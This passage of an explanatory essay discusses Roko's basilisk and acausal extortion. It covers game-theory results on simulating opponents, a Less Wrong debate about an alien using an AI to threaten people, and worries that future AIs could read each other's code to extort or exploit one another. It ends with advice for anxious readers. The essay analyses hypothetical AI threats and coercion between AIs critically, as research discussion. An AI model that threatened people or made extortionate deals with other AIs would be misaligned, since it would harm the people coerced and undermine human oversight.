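If simulation becomes cheaper, the company steals less, but the saver doesn't simulate more often. With these figures, she would stop simulating altogether if it cost more than $20,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that nobody simulates when the price is too high. They also prove that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation allows an outcome better for both players.

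In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, however, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can even hurt both players. In one example, two people could start a successful business together, and one of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. If her partner can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the profits.

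Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always does whatever is best for itself once it knows the other player's choice. This rules out Roko's threat, because an AI like that wouldn't spend resources punishing someone for a choice she had already made. It also wouldn't spend resources simulating her. A simulation is worth only as much as the simulator gains from knowing the other player's choice, and the AI gains nothing if its best response is to do nothing whether she complied or refused.

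Being predictable can help the person who is simulated. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver can foresee what the other will do and always responds in the way that is best for himself, the other can keep going straight, because the first will swerve. Kovařík and colleagues show that when a subsidy more than covers the cost of simulation, the outcome that favours the simulator disappears from such games. This supports refusing threats, but only against an agent that responds sensibly to a refusal, not one that has committed itself to punishing refusals however much that harms it.

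The model is also limited because it assumes that only one player can simulate the other, that the simulation is perfect, and that the simulated player can't tell it is in a test. It further assumes that the player in the test is the one in the real game, but a company might hand over fake source code or change the code afterwards.

### An alien or a human with an AI

Perhaps the threatener could be easier to understand than a superintelligence. A Less Wrong user accepted that people can't model a very capable AI, but imagined an alien, or an ordinary human, who controls one. The alien lives in another branch of the universe, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and uses the AI to simulate people elsewhere. When the alien sees that a person has thought of this possibility, it threatens to mistreat copies of her unless she does a particular thing. She only has to model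 the alien, which uses the AI to model her.

One reply is that the threatened person may know nothing about a simpler mind. People have no information about any alien, and they can't reliably predict even a human stranger, despite a lifetime's experience of other humans. She would also have to model the alien observing her and reasoning about her response, so she can't entirely leave out the AI's model of her.

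Another commenter pressed the user to say what the alien wanted. The user answered that it could be anything, including which flavour of ice cream she ordered, and that the danger lay in understanding how such threats work. The commenter asked how it could be rational to blackmail someone who doesn't know the demand. This objection seems decisive. If she can't tell what the alien wants, its threat can't make her more likely to do it. In terms of the earlier formula, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal, so the alien gains nothing by following through. Knowing how threats work in general doesn't change this. (Imagining other aliens with opposite demands, as the user did, runs into the problem of rival threateners.)

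The alien would also have trouble finding her. A third commenter argued that reading what happens in another quantum branch would take far more computing than physics allows. Without observing her, the alien's AI could only generate possible people, and it couldn't tell which of them were real.

Putting an alien or a human in charge of the AI doesn't solve the problem of follow-through, because whoever controls it would still prefer people to believe the threat without having to carry it out. However, a human who can contact his target during her lifetime can tell her what he wants and show that he means it, but that is ordinary extortion, and she can go to the police.

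### AIs that can read each other

The obstacles that protect people from acausal extortion by AIs may not protect future AI systems from one another. One Less Wrong reader agreed that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worried about what happens after people build advanced AI. Two AIs might be able to read each other's code, verify each other's commitments and run each other with little compute, which people can't do.

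In program games, the programs can read each other, which allows exploitation as well as fair cooperation. In Oesterheld's game, for example, one owner can submit a program that gives the $3 only 60 per cent of the time, and only if the opponent's program always gives. If it does, the opponent's owner gets $1.80 on average and the first owner gets $3.40. This unfair arrangement is an equilibrium because the opponent's owner would get only $1 by refusing.

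Critch is more optimistic. He thinks people have focused too much on deals between two agents. A civilisation that could reason about distant others would have many of them to consider, so it would do better to ask what nearly all of them could accept. He expects the answer to include norms of respecting boundaries, such as not interfering with others without their consent. In his view, moral philosophers already do something similar when they ask which rules everyone could endorse.

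Readers raised several doubts about Critch's argument. One asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their goals into a single compromise instead of agreeing on norms. Another thought that human morality probably reflects conditions on Earth, that nobody has a convincing mathematical case for the role of boundaries, and that searching for proofs is too slow outside simple games. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he says his argument doesn't make AI safe.

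The reader who worried about AIs wanted people to build systems good enough at philosophy to correct their users' mistakes about these questions before acting on them. A frightened person can't do much about that alone, and the problem gives no future AI a reason to punish her now.

### Readers who can't stop worrying

A Less Wrong moderator reports that about once a month, a new user arrives worried about Roko's argument or something like it. Others used to explain why such threats don't work, but the newcomer would bring up a special case the explanation hadn't covered, and no further explanation was ever enough.

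He thinks many of these people are caught in a loop of anxiety, in which looking for reassurance keeps the worry going. The user who proposed the alien variant accepted that this partly described him, but he wanted arguments, and said that telling him to think about something else was like telling a depressed person to be happy. The moderator compared him instead to a depressed person who gives a particular reason why life is bad, and who would still be depressed if a friend disproved it.

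He advises people to stop trying to end the fear by understanding the subject thoroughly, and to find something else interesting to think about. He recommends sleep, food, time with friends and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is hard. Talking to a friend in person or by video is likely to help more than messaging. He also suggests seeing a therapist, or asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. He guesses that more than 30 per cent of people who have worried about this for over a month have symptoms that call for medical help.

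He says these are first guesses, because he hasn't seen how anyone who was very worried stopped worrying. But he knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously without fearing extortion. Some of them work on AI safety, and others hold ordinary jobs, go hiking or make music.
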